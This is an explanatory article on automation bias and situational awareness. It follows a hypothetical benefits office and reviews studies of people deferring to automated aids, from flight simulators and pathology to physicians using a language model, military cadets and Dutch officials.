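# Automation bias and the loss of situational awareness in institutional decisions

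## How automated judgement enters an institution's decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. Situational awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will follow. Researchers developed both ideas largely by studying cockpits and control rooms. The ideas now also apply to courts, benefit offices, hospitals, employers and armed forces, where officials increasingly decide cases with the help of an automated score or recommendation. Officials are supposed to check these outputs, but this protects people only if they notice when the system is wrong.

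### One claim in a benefits office

An imaginary benefits office receives 10,000 claims for income support a month. A claimant fills in an online form, and the office's software collects her tax record, her address history and three months of bank transactions. A statistical model uses these inputs to compute a score for how likely the claim is to be ineligible. Her claim scores 78 out of 100. The office has set the threshold for suspect claims at 70, so the software flags hers. An official opens the file and sees a recommendation to refuse the claim because of undeclared income. He reads the summary, finds nothing odd in it and signs, and the claimant receives a refusal letter.

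The undeclared income was her brother's repayment of a loan in two instalments. The bank records show the money coming in but not the reason, which the official could have learned with a telephone call. Facts that bear on a case but are not among the system's inputs are the context of the case.

Suppose the tool's recommendation is wrong in 5% of claims, or 500 a month. Some of these errors are false positives, which are flags on claims that the office should pay, like the one above. The rest are false negatives, which are ineligible claims that the tool doesn't flag. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are ineligible, and the errors consist of 300 false positives and 200 false negatives, then the tool flags 1,100 claims, 800 of them correctly. Its recommendations to refuse are therefore wrong 27% of the time (300 of 1,100), and its recommendations to pay are wrong about 2% of the time (200 of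 8,900). The gap arises because eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones nine to one, and an official who knows only that the tool is right 95% of the time cannot calculate it.

Lowering the threshold to 60 would stop more improper payments but turn away more people who qualify, and raising it to 80 would do the reverse. Calculation alone cannot settle which is better, so somebody in the office has to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept for each improper payment stopped. The official at the screen usually had no part in that decision, and if the screen shows only the flag, he cannot tell a score of 71 from a score of 99.

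If 20 officials share the work, each handles 500 claims a month, or 25 a working day. Roughly one of those 25 claims comes with a wrong recommendation, and nothing on the screen shows which one.

The tool in this office is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Under full automation, the letter would go out without anyone opening the file. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, which here means paying a flagged claimant. Overrides can correct some of the 500 wrong recommendations but also reverse some of the 9,500 right ones, so many overrides do not by themselves show that officials are checking well.

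In principle, software that supports a human decision is distinct from software that makes the decision itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates the difference with a spam filter, which sorts messages with no person involved, and a bank employee who decides on a loan after reading a computer's assessment of the customer's credit. He adds that many risks of discrimination are similar in both, since people may follow a computer's advice blindly or to reduce their own responsibility. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, points out that by the time software produces a recommendation, it has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from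 them. If the official accepts the recommendation mainly because a computer produced it, the process is in effect automated, a condition for which Wagner (2019) coined the word "quasi-automation".

The EDPS describes a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS bases this on observers' remarks rather than a count of how often officers overrode the tool. Officers may also have agreed with the tool frequently because it was usually right.

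### Four stages, and the person's place in the loop

"Automating a decision" can mean several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages that designers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the benefits office, the software gathers the records and computes the score, but it only recommends a decision. After someone signs, the software prints and posts the letter.

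Each stage can also be automated to a greater or lesser degree. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, separates the type of automation (the part of human information processing that the machine supports) from its level (how control is divided between person and machine). The best-known measure of level is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without regard to the person. Near the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. One step up, it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

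Checks need to cover each stage because an error made at one stage carries into the next. The software gathered bank records without the reason for each payment, so the brother's loan reached the official as evidence of "undeclared income". However carefully he weighs what is on the screen, he will refuse the claim unless he goes back to check how the facts were gathered.

The four stages are a good vocabulary for describing what a system does, but they are less useful to a designer who needs to predict how an official will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the predictions often fail to match real operation.

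A second set of terms describes the person's role in relation to the "loop", the control cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing again. A person in the loop has to act before anything takes effect, as the signing official does. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it in time, as the official would if refusals went out automatically after 24 hours unless he intervened. A person over the loop sets the threshold, studies samples and monthly figures, and decides whether the office should keep using the tool, but handles no individual cases. Writers use these terms differently, especially "over the loop".

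All three positions can count as human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can understand, check, correct or stop an automated system. The EDPS concentrates on oversight during live operation, because someone can still intervene before an output takes effect. It would like a welfare system to pass difficult claims to an official, such as those where income records conflict with the income declared. It also warns that such systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence. In the case of the brother's loan, for example, the data showed no gaps or conflicts, and nothing in them marked the claim as unusual.

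### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers faced the problem of relying on people to check automated systems long before benefit offices did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define it more bluntly as a solution that increases the problem.

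A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of the job, and with them the practice that would have prepared the operator for the hard parts that remain. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while inexperienced operators cause it to swing back and forth around the target. Because manual skill decays without use, a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

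Knowledge also decays, because people more readily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge argued that operators cannot reliably monitor an automated system for long, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even a fully attentive operator has to check a computer that the owners installed because it does the job better. If the computer weighs more factors than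 the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its working. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, in a field where the owners had already found human judgement inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". For people to check a computer in detail, it would have to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

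The systems that fail least often may need the most investment in training, because the people who run them have the least experience with failure.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and some of it does not apply to an office. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while a benefits official can usually put a file aside, and Bainbridge herself thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But errors are harder to notice in an office. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a runaway process eventually becomes obvious. A wrongful refusal looks the same as a rightful one, and nobody in the office learns of it unless the claimant objects. The official then lacks the feedback that, on Bainbridge's account, builds skill. Having the software pay the 8,900 unflagged claims and send only the 1,100 flagged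 ones to staff would not help, because new recruits would see only suspect claims and never learn what an ordinary one looks like.

### From the counter to the screen, and past it

Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful decisions based on the individual case. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes public employees who have a great deal of discretion and deal directly with citizens, including teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court staff. Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of these "street-level bureaucrats" effectively become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended. Their discretion was meant to let them fit general rules to particular people, but huge caseloads pushed them into processing people in bulk, and at worst into favouritism and stereotyping. Lipsky counted "rubberstamping" applications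 among their ways of coping, so officials were signing applications without reading them before computers were involved.

The Netherlands had been handing decisions about people over to machines for more than a decade when Lipsky wrote that he did not believe society was prepared to do so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change through student grants and speeding fines.

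Dutch student grant officials once knew most of their students. They telephoned to ask how the students were getting on, and they estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, since a printed template needs fixed categories, which in turn need fixed questions. By the early 1980s officials were formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application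 only if the student lodged an objection.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. From 1990 cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce the fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

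Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of organisation along this path:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Role of computing | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | Systems designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

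The borders are soft. They class the grants agency after 1986 as screen-level, although its computer was already deciding without any official's judgement.

Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in automation. A decision made by software is not swayed by an official seeing who came by car. They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. The same research found most of the errors where the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis inferred, in a footnote, that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three arrangements from a constitutional point of view. That is a tentative remark about one body of research, but it concerns the arrangement that lawmakers and managers now often choose as the safe one.

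Discretion in these agencies passed to the software's designers, who had to decide what a vague term in the statute would mean in code. Those who programmed the Dutch student finance rules chose a reading of the travel expenses provision that an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in software affects every case to which the rule applies, not just the cases one official handles. Bovens and Zouridis also feared a new arbitrariness, caused by rigidity instead of favouritism, because facts that mattered to one person's case would be lost when the case was entered into the system.

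Zouridis and Bovens drew these conclusions from two Dutch agencies and limited them to large organisations that handle thousands of cases under detailed rules. They left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. In a later paper (Zouridis and Bovens, 2020), they wrote that organisations which once employed large numbers of street-level bureaucrats are now better understood as system-level bureaucracies.

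The hypothetical benefits office has only partly automated its decisions. Software displays a recommendation on a screen, but an official still signs each of the 10,000 decisions, and the office relies on him to supply what the software lacks. This raises two questions. The first is how his attention changes when he sees the recommendation before the evidence and it turns out to be right 19 times in 20. The second is how using one model and one threshold for every file affects the pattern of decisions across all 10,000 claimants, since a fact missing from the inputs is missing for everyone.

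## Automation bias: definition and evidence

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied people working with automated aids, coined the term "automation bias" for using automation as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant information seeking and processing. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that works well enough most of the time. Automation bias can happen when someone like the benefits official sees a recommendation before the evidence. His agreement with the software counts as automation bias only if its output replaces work he would otherwise have done, such as reading the bank statements and asking what they mean.

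Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a claimant has not declared a second wage, and her claim scores 45, well under the threshold of 70. The wage appears every month in the statements on file, but there is no flag, so the official approves the payment without opening them. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Suppose the bank entry for the brother's money reads "loan repayment, 2 of 2" and the official signs the refusal anyway.

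In the original example, only a telephone call would have revealed the reason for the payment. Whether the official's signature was a commission error therefore depends on whether information he could get only by calling counts as "available". In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka uses a wide definition that also covers people who follow a directive "at the expense of verifying it". Under that definition, his failure to call would make the signature a commission error. Skitka also separates two explanations of commission errors. People may act before they have looked for other information, or they may see it and give it less weight because it did not come from the machine. A rule that officials must open the bank statements could help in the first case, but it would do little for an official who has read the words "loan repayment" and still believes the software.

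### Neighbouring terms

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that a person assumes is working. It concerns how often the person checks the system, while automation bias concerns how the person reaches a decision. An official who stops sampling claims the system has not flagged is complacent even if none of those claims contains an error. If one does and the official pays it, complacency has led to an omission error.

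*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes anchoring as giving disproportionate weight to the first piece of information one receives. That information could equally be a colleague's guess or a machine's output. Anchoring can also be partial. An official who would have put a claimant's monthly income at 400 euros, and who settles on 700 after seeing the software's figure of 1,000, has rejected the software's answer but still moved halfway towards it.

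Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the term for rejecting an algorithm's recommendation in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes even when the evidence favours the algorithm. They point out that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may be using them well. The same official can also make both errors, for example by accepting every income calculation and dismissing every medical score.

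Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) proposed it as an alternative to automation bias in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. For example, officials might accept an automated warning about a claimant with a foreign surname but question the same warning about anyone else. An office that counted only its total number of overrides would not notice this difference.

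The newest of these terms is "cognitive surrender", from Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). It means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that the answer displaces both intuition and deliberate thought. In their first experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. These people were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Cognitive surrender overlaps heavily with commission errors, but the puzzles came with no case file to check, so people gave up their own reasoning rather than a search for evidence.

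### Skitka's flight task

People also miss events when they work without automation, so showing that automation causes omission errors requires comparing people with and without an aid on the same events. Skitka did this in the first of her NASA studies. Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time at a simulated flight display. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press a coloured button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, another when a gauge entered its red zone, and a reset button when several gauges went red together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. The eight trials contained 100 of these events and lasted a little over an hour in total.

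Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that conflicted with the instruments. Skitka therefore described it as 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives, although it was right on only 88 of the 100 events. She told the students that the aid could miss events and give wrong directions, and that their other instruments were always accurate.

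Of the six events that the aid did not announce, the unaided students missed an average of 0.18 (3%), and the aided students missed 2.44 (41%). Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, so these figures exclude wrong button presses. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

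The aided students nevertheless scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Skitka's averages show how this happened once they are separated by type of event:

| Type of event | Number | Aided students correct | Unaided students correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right directive | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid gave no notice | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
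| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The "about 6" is an inference from the unaided students' total. They received no directives, so they had no wrong ones to follow. Busy with the joystick, they missed or mishandled about 16 of the 88 ordinary events, and the aid prevented most of these errors. But its users made about 6 more errors than unaided students did on the 12 events where the aid failed. That is a large share of those 12 events but a small share of all 100.

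The overall score weights every event equally. If a mistake on one of the twelve events had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good. A benefits office makes the same kind of comparison when it weighs a few wrongful refusals against many small overpayments.

Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain the errors. On average, the students thought it was right about 82% of the time, which was below its true accuracy on both of Skitka's measures. Aided students also tracked the circle no better and found the session just as difficult, so the aid does not seem to have freed up attention. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered the questionnaire after the trials, so some may have been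 describing what they had just noticed themselves doing.

The participants were students earning course credit, and no real aircraft were at risk. The comparison is still unusually well controlled, since both groups faced identical events and only one had the aid. It shows that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have caught. The 41% rate is specific to this task and should not be applied to office work.

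### Attention as the common cause

Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias separately, complacency mostly in people monitoring machinery and automation bias in people taking advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both bodies of work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and proposed that attention links them.

One account of automation bias begins with a person's readiness to leave a machine unchecked, which differs between individuals and grows as the machine builds a record of reliability. This readiness matters most when other tasks compete for attention. The person then checks the raw information less often or takes in only part of it, and may even look at a contradictory reading without registering what it means. If the machine is working properly, the lapse has no consequences, which makes the person readier to leave it unchecked next time. If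 the machine fails and the person notices, they become more watchful for a while. Omission and commission errors can therefore both result from paying too little attention to available information.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when people handle several tasks at once, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not disappear with simple practice. This fits Skitka's experiment, where participants had to attend constantly to a joystick. It also explains how people can rely heavily on an aid that they rate as mediocre. They only need to have something else to do and to have found recently that checking made no difference.

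The feedback also explains why a more reliable system's rare errors can be harder to catch. At 99.5% accuracy, the benefits official would meet a wrong recommendation about once every eight working days, instead of about once a day. A week of careful checking might turn up nothing, and he would have as little practice with failure as Bainbridge's plant operators. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that participants made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

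A more accurate tool can harm fewer people even when officials catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose officials catch half of the errors when a tool is 95% accurate, but only a tenth when it is 99.5% accurate. Out of 10,000 claims, the less accurate tool produces 500 wrong recommendations, of which 250 go uncorrected, while the more accurate one produces 50, of which 45 go uncorrected. But an official is much less likely to notice any given error by the more accurate tool, and an office that justifies the tool by pointing to its human check is relying on officials to notice those errors.

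### Whether deference is a mistake at all

Calling all this a bias may be unfair to the official. If the tool is right 95% of the time and he would be right 85% of the time alone, he will make 500 mistakes in 10,000 claims by always following it and 1,500 by ignoring it. Skitka's experiment gives this objection some support. A student who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, over four points better than the average unaided student. The aided students scored only slightly higher, at 88.67.

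A student could also use the aid without obeying it blindly. Someone who matched the aided group on the 88 ordinary events and the unaided group on the other twelve would have scored nearly 95, about six points more than the aided students did. It is less clear whether anyone could achieve this, because Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people withdraw the attention needed to catch those twelve events once a machine is also monitoring.

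The tool's general accuracy is also the wrong number to use once the official has seen evidence about the particular case. Suppose a note such as "loan repayment" appears in 60% of the month's 300 wrongly flagged files and 5% of the 800 rightly flagged ones, which is 180 and 40 files respectively. An official who finds such a note should conclude that the tool has an 82% chance (180 in 220) of being wrong about that file, however good it is in general. The contradiction was stronger in Skitka's task. She had told the students that the instruments were always right, so anyone who saw a gauge disagree with the aid had no reason to follow the aid.

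Whether an official should have checked a file depends on how long it takes to find an error. If ten minutes with a file is enough to reveal any error in it, checking the 1,100 flagged claims takes about 183 hours a month and finds 300 errors, or one for every 37 minutes of work. Checking the 8,900 unflagged claims takes about 1,480 hours and finds 200 errors, or one for every seven and a half hours. An office could reasonably decide not to check the unflagged claims. Signing refusals of the flagged claims unread is much harder to defend, since more than a quarter of them are wrong and each mistake takes away someone's income. Deferring to a tool can therefore be sensible for some of its outputs and careless for others.

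A researcher who wants to call reliance on a machine a bias has to show that people followed its output and were wrong, and that they could have found evidence against it with reasonable effort. There must also be some reason to think they would have decided correctly without the output. This is the hardest part to establish, because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the advice.

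### Counting correct judgements that wrong advice reverses

One way around the difficulty is to have people judge a case alone first and then judge it again with the machine's advice. A researcher can then count the cases in which a correct first judgement became wrong after wrong advice. The medical literature calls such a reversal a negative consultation, and Goddard and colleagues recommended it as a measure of automation bias in a 2012 review. The most informative rate is

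reversal rate = correct first judgements changed to agree with wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements that met wrong advice.

Suppose an official records his judgment on 200 files before seeing the tool's. The tool is wrong on ten of them. He had judged eight of those ten correctly, but he switches to the tool's answer on two of the eight, a reversal rate of 25%. Published studies often divide by all files instead, which would give 1% for the same behaviour. A fair assessment also counts reversals in the other direction. If the official was wrong on 28 files where the tool was right, and corrected 20 of them, the tool helped him ten times as often as it misled him.

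Recording a first judgement forces people to examine the evidence, which automation bias leads them to skip. The effect could well be larger than this method suggests in an office where the recommendation comes first. The method also provides little information about omission errors, for which Skitka's comparison between aided and unaided groups works better.

Rosbach and colleagues applied the measure to 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then assessed them again after a two-week break with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, they assessed half of the images under time pressure. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the percentage above or below 25%, the minimum needed for one form of DNA sequencing.

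Experts were more accurate overall with the AI system, but in about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. That is about 39 of 560 assessments if every expert completed all of them. Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other medical fields report rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all aided assessments, including those in which the prediction was right and could not have misled anyone. Since the system was highly accurate on about half of the images, the rate among cases where it was wrong was probably at least twice as high.

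The machine may not have caused all of those reversals. People's estimates of such images are known to vary, and an expert who writes 27% one day and 23% two weeks later has crossed the threshold. The experiment had no group that made both assessments unaided, which would have shown how many reversals occur without the machine.

Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, although the estimates in those cases lay further from the truth. The experiment also measured anchoring, for which researchers commonly use the "weight of advice":

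weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

An expert who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI prediction counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. They acknowledge that giving about half the weight to honest, independent advice is generally rational, so an effect of this size is not by itself evidence of error. More experienced experts relied on the system less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

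### Physicians with a language model

Estimating tumour percentages is a narrow task. Language models give diagnoses with reasons in fluent prose, which may make their wrong answers harder for a physician to resist. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

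Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial compares bad advice with good advice, and the good advice probably raised physicians' scores. Because no group worked without a model, part of the gap may reflect missed help rather than harm. The trial therefore shows that wrong output from a language model carries through into physicians' reasoning, even after training, but it doesn't measure how many of them would have reached the right diagnosis alone. Errors may also be rarer in practice than the trial's three cases in six, which on Parasuraman and Manzey's account would make them harder to notice.

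### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a military task that involved identifying aircraft. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

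Participants had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to follow wrong advice must have been right at first, as in the reversals counted in the pathology study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features, such reversals made up 9.0% of all the public's trials with AI advice and 3.9% of the cadets'. Among trials in which the AI advice was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and other differences, were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

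Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they identified 77% correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so the rational-reliance objection applies fully to them. Practice scores did not predict reversals in the statistical model, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in that time.

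Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion at about 45% in both groups. This is a share of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who kept their first answer because the AI system had agreed with it, which is not aversion. The figure therefore may not show that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst made little difference in either group.

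### The Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three experiments focused on that last comparison. They asked participants to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance, described as 95% accurate. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow.

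The figures show how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| Experiment | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. The differences among citizens were small and could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the human experts. They were tested shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm in childcare benefits had brought down the government. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

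These results are limited evidence against automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined it as following an algorithm more than an equivalent human adviser. Mosier and Skitka defined it as letting automated output replace one's own search for evidence, without any comparison to human advice. If officials deferred too much, but equally, to software and consultants, the Dutch design would detect no automation bias. Most participants deferred to neither, but the task had no correct answer. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy might reasonably have followed the score, and the roughly nine in ten who rejected it might have undervalued good advice.

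The conditions in the Dutch experiment were also nearly the opposite of Skitka's. Her students had a demanding second task, only seconds to respond and dozens of correct prompts before most of the aid's errors. The Dutch participants made one decision, saw the contradictory evidence in the same table as the score and had no experience of the system being right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. An official who handles 25 files a day with a tool he has used for a year is in a position closer to that of Skitka's students, although neither experiment followed officials through an ordinary caseload.

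The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the abstract of the Dutch paper implies. In the second experiment, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, for some participants and a typical Dutch surname for others. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% dismissed the Dutch teacher. This difference is significant by the usual standard only if one assumes its direction in advance (p = 0.042, against 0.083 without the assumption). Most of it came from participants who believed that humans had produced the score, of whom 12.9% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% the Dutch teacher. Among those who believed an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, although the experiment was too small to establish that the two sources differed.

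The civil servants did the reverse, dismissing 5.0% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of the Dutch ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They also concede that civil servants answering a survey on a panel linked to the government may have wanted to appear fair.

Court records offer evidence that does not depend on how people wish to appear in a survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial detention decisions in 2011. Judges there were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The study is observational, so the judges may have been responding to other differences between the cases. If they were not, the judges added a disparity that the scores did not contain.

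## Situational awareness and how automation weakens it

Situational awareness concerns what a person knows when making a decision. Researchers on automation bias count wrong decisions, which does not reveal that knowledge. The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, she divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future.

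She had pilots in mind, but each level has a counterpart in decisions about people:

| Level | Benefit claim | Bail hearing | Heart examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Two equal deposits came from one person | The defendant missed a court date last year | There is a whooshing sound between beats |
| Understanding | The money repays a loan and is not income | He was in hospital that day | The sound comes from a leaking valve |
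| Projecting | A refusal would leave her unable to pay next month's rent | He will probably attend if released | The patient will probably get worse without treatment |

Software in a benefits office supplies the facts for the first level of situational awareness, but it also supplies an interpretation and a forecast for the other two. It labels deposits "undeclared income", which is an interpretation, and assigns a risk score, which is a forecast. The official can accept both without interpreting the deposits or making a forecast himself.

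### Measuring awareness, and whether it explains anything

Researchers measure awareness by interrupting the task. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, a simulator freezes at moments the participant cannot predict. The screens go blank, and the participant answers questions about what was happening, such as how high the aircraft was, which other aircraft posed a threat and where it would be in two minutes. Researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

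A benefits office could blank the screen just after an official signs a refusal and ask him which payments led to the flag and who else lives in the household. The answers would need careful interpretation because the method partly tests memory. Unlike a pilot, who has to keep his altitude in mind, an official can reread the file and find it unchanged.

Some researchers doubt that situational awareness explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that terms of this kind merely relabel the failure, because investigators infer from a crash that the crew had lost awareness and then cite that loss as the cause. Accident statistics are open to the same objection, since reviewers already know how each flight ended. Endsley, for example, reports that problems with awareness were a major cause of 88% of the accidents associated with human error in a review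 of major airlines from 1989 to 1992.

Endsley answers that awareness, decision and performance are separate. A pilot can understand a situation and still choose badly, or understand little and succeed by luck. Researchers can test this by freezing a simulator and recording what people know before anyone knows the outcome. If people with low scores then recover more slowly from a failure, the researchers have learned something from the scores that the failure alone would not have shown. The objection still applies when a manager hears of a wrongful refusal and concludes from that alone that the official "lost awareness".

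### Knowing the case and knowing the system

A person who works with automation has to keep track of both the case and the state of the system. Endsley uses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, to illustrate how the two interact. The crew accepted the controllers' offer of a different runway and had to reprogram the flight computer while descending. They entered R for a beacon called Rozo, but in the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali.

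The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course, then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards their route but continued to descend. They knew their altitude, but Endsley finds no indication that they knew how close the ground was. The display showed their path clearly from above but did not show the terrain. Their confusion about what the computer was doing had taken up attention that they needed to keep track of the mountains.

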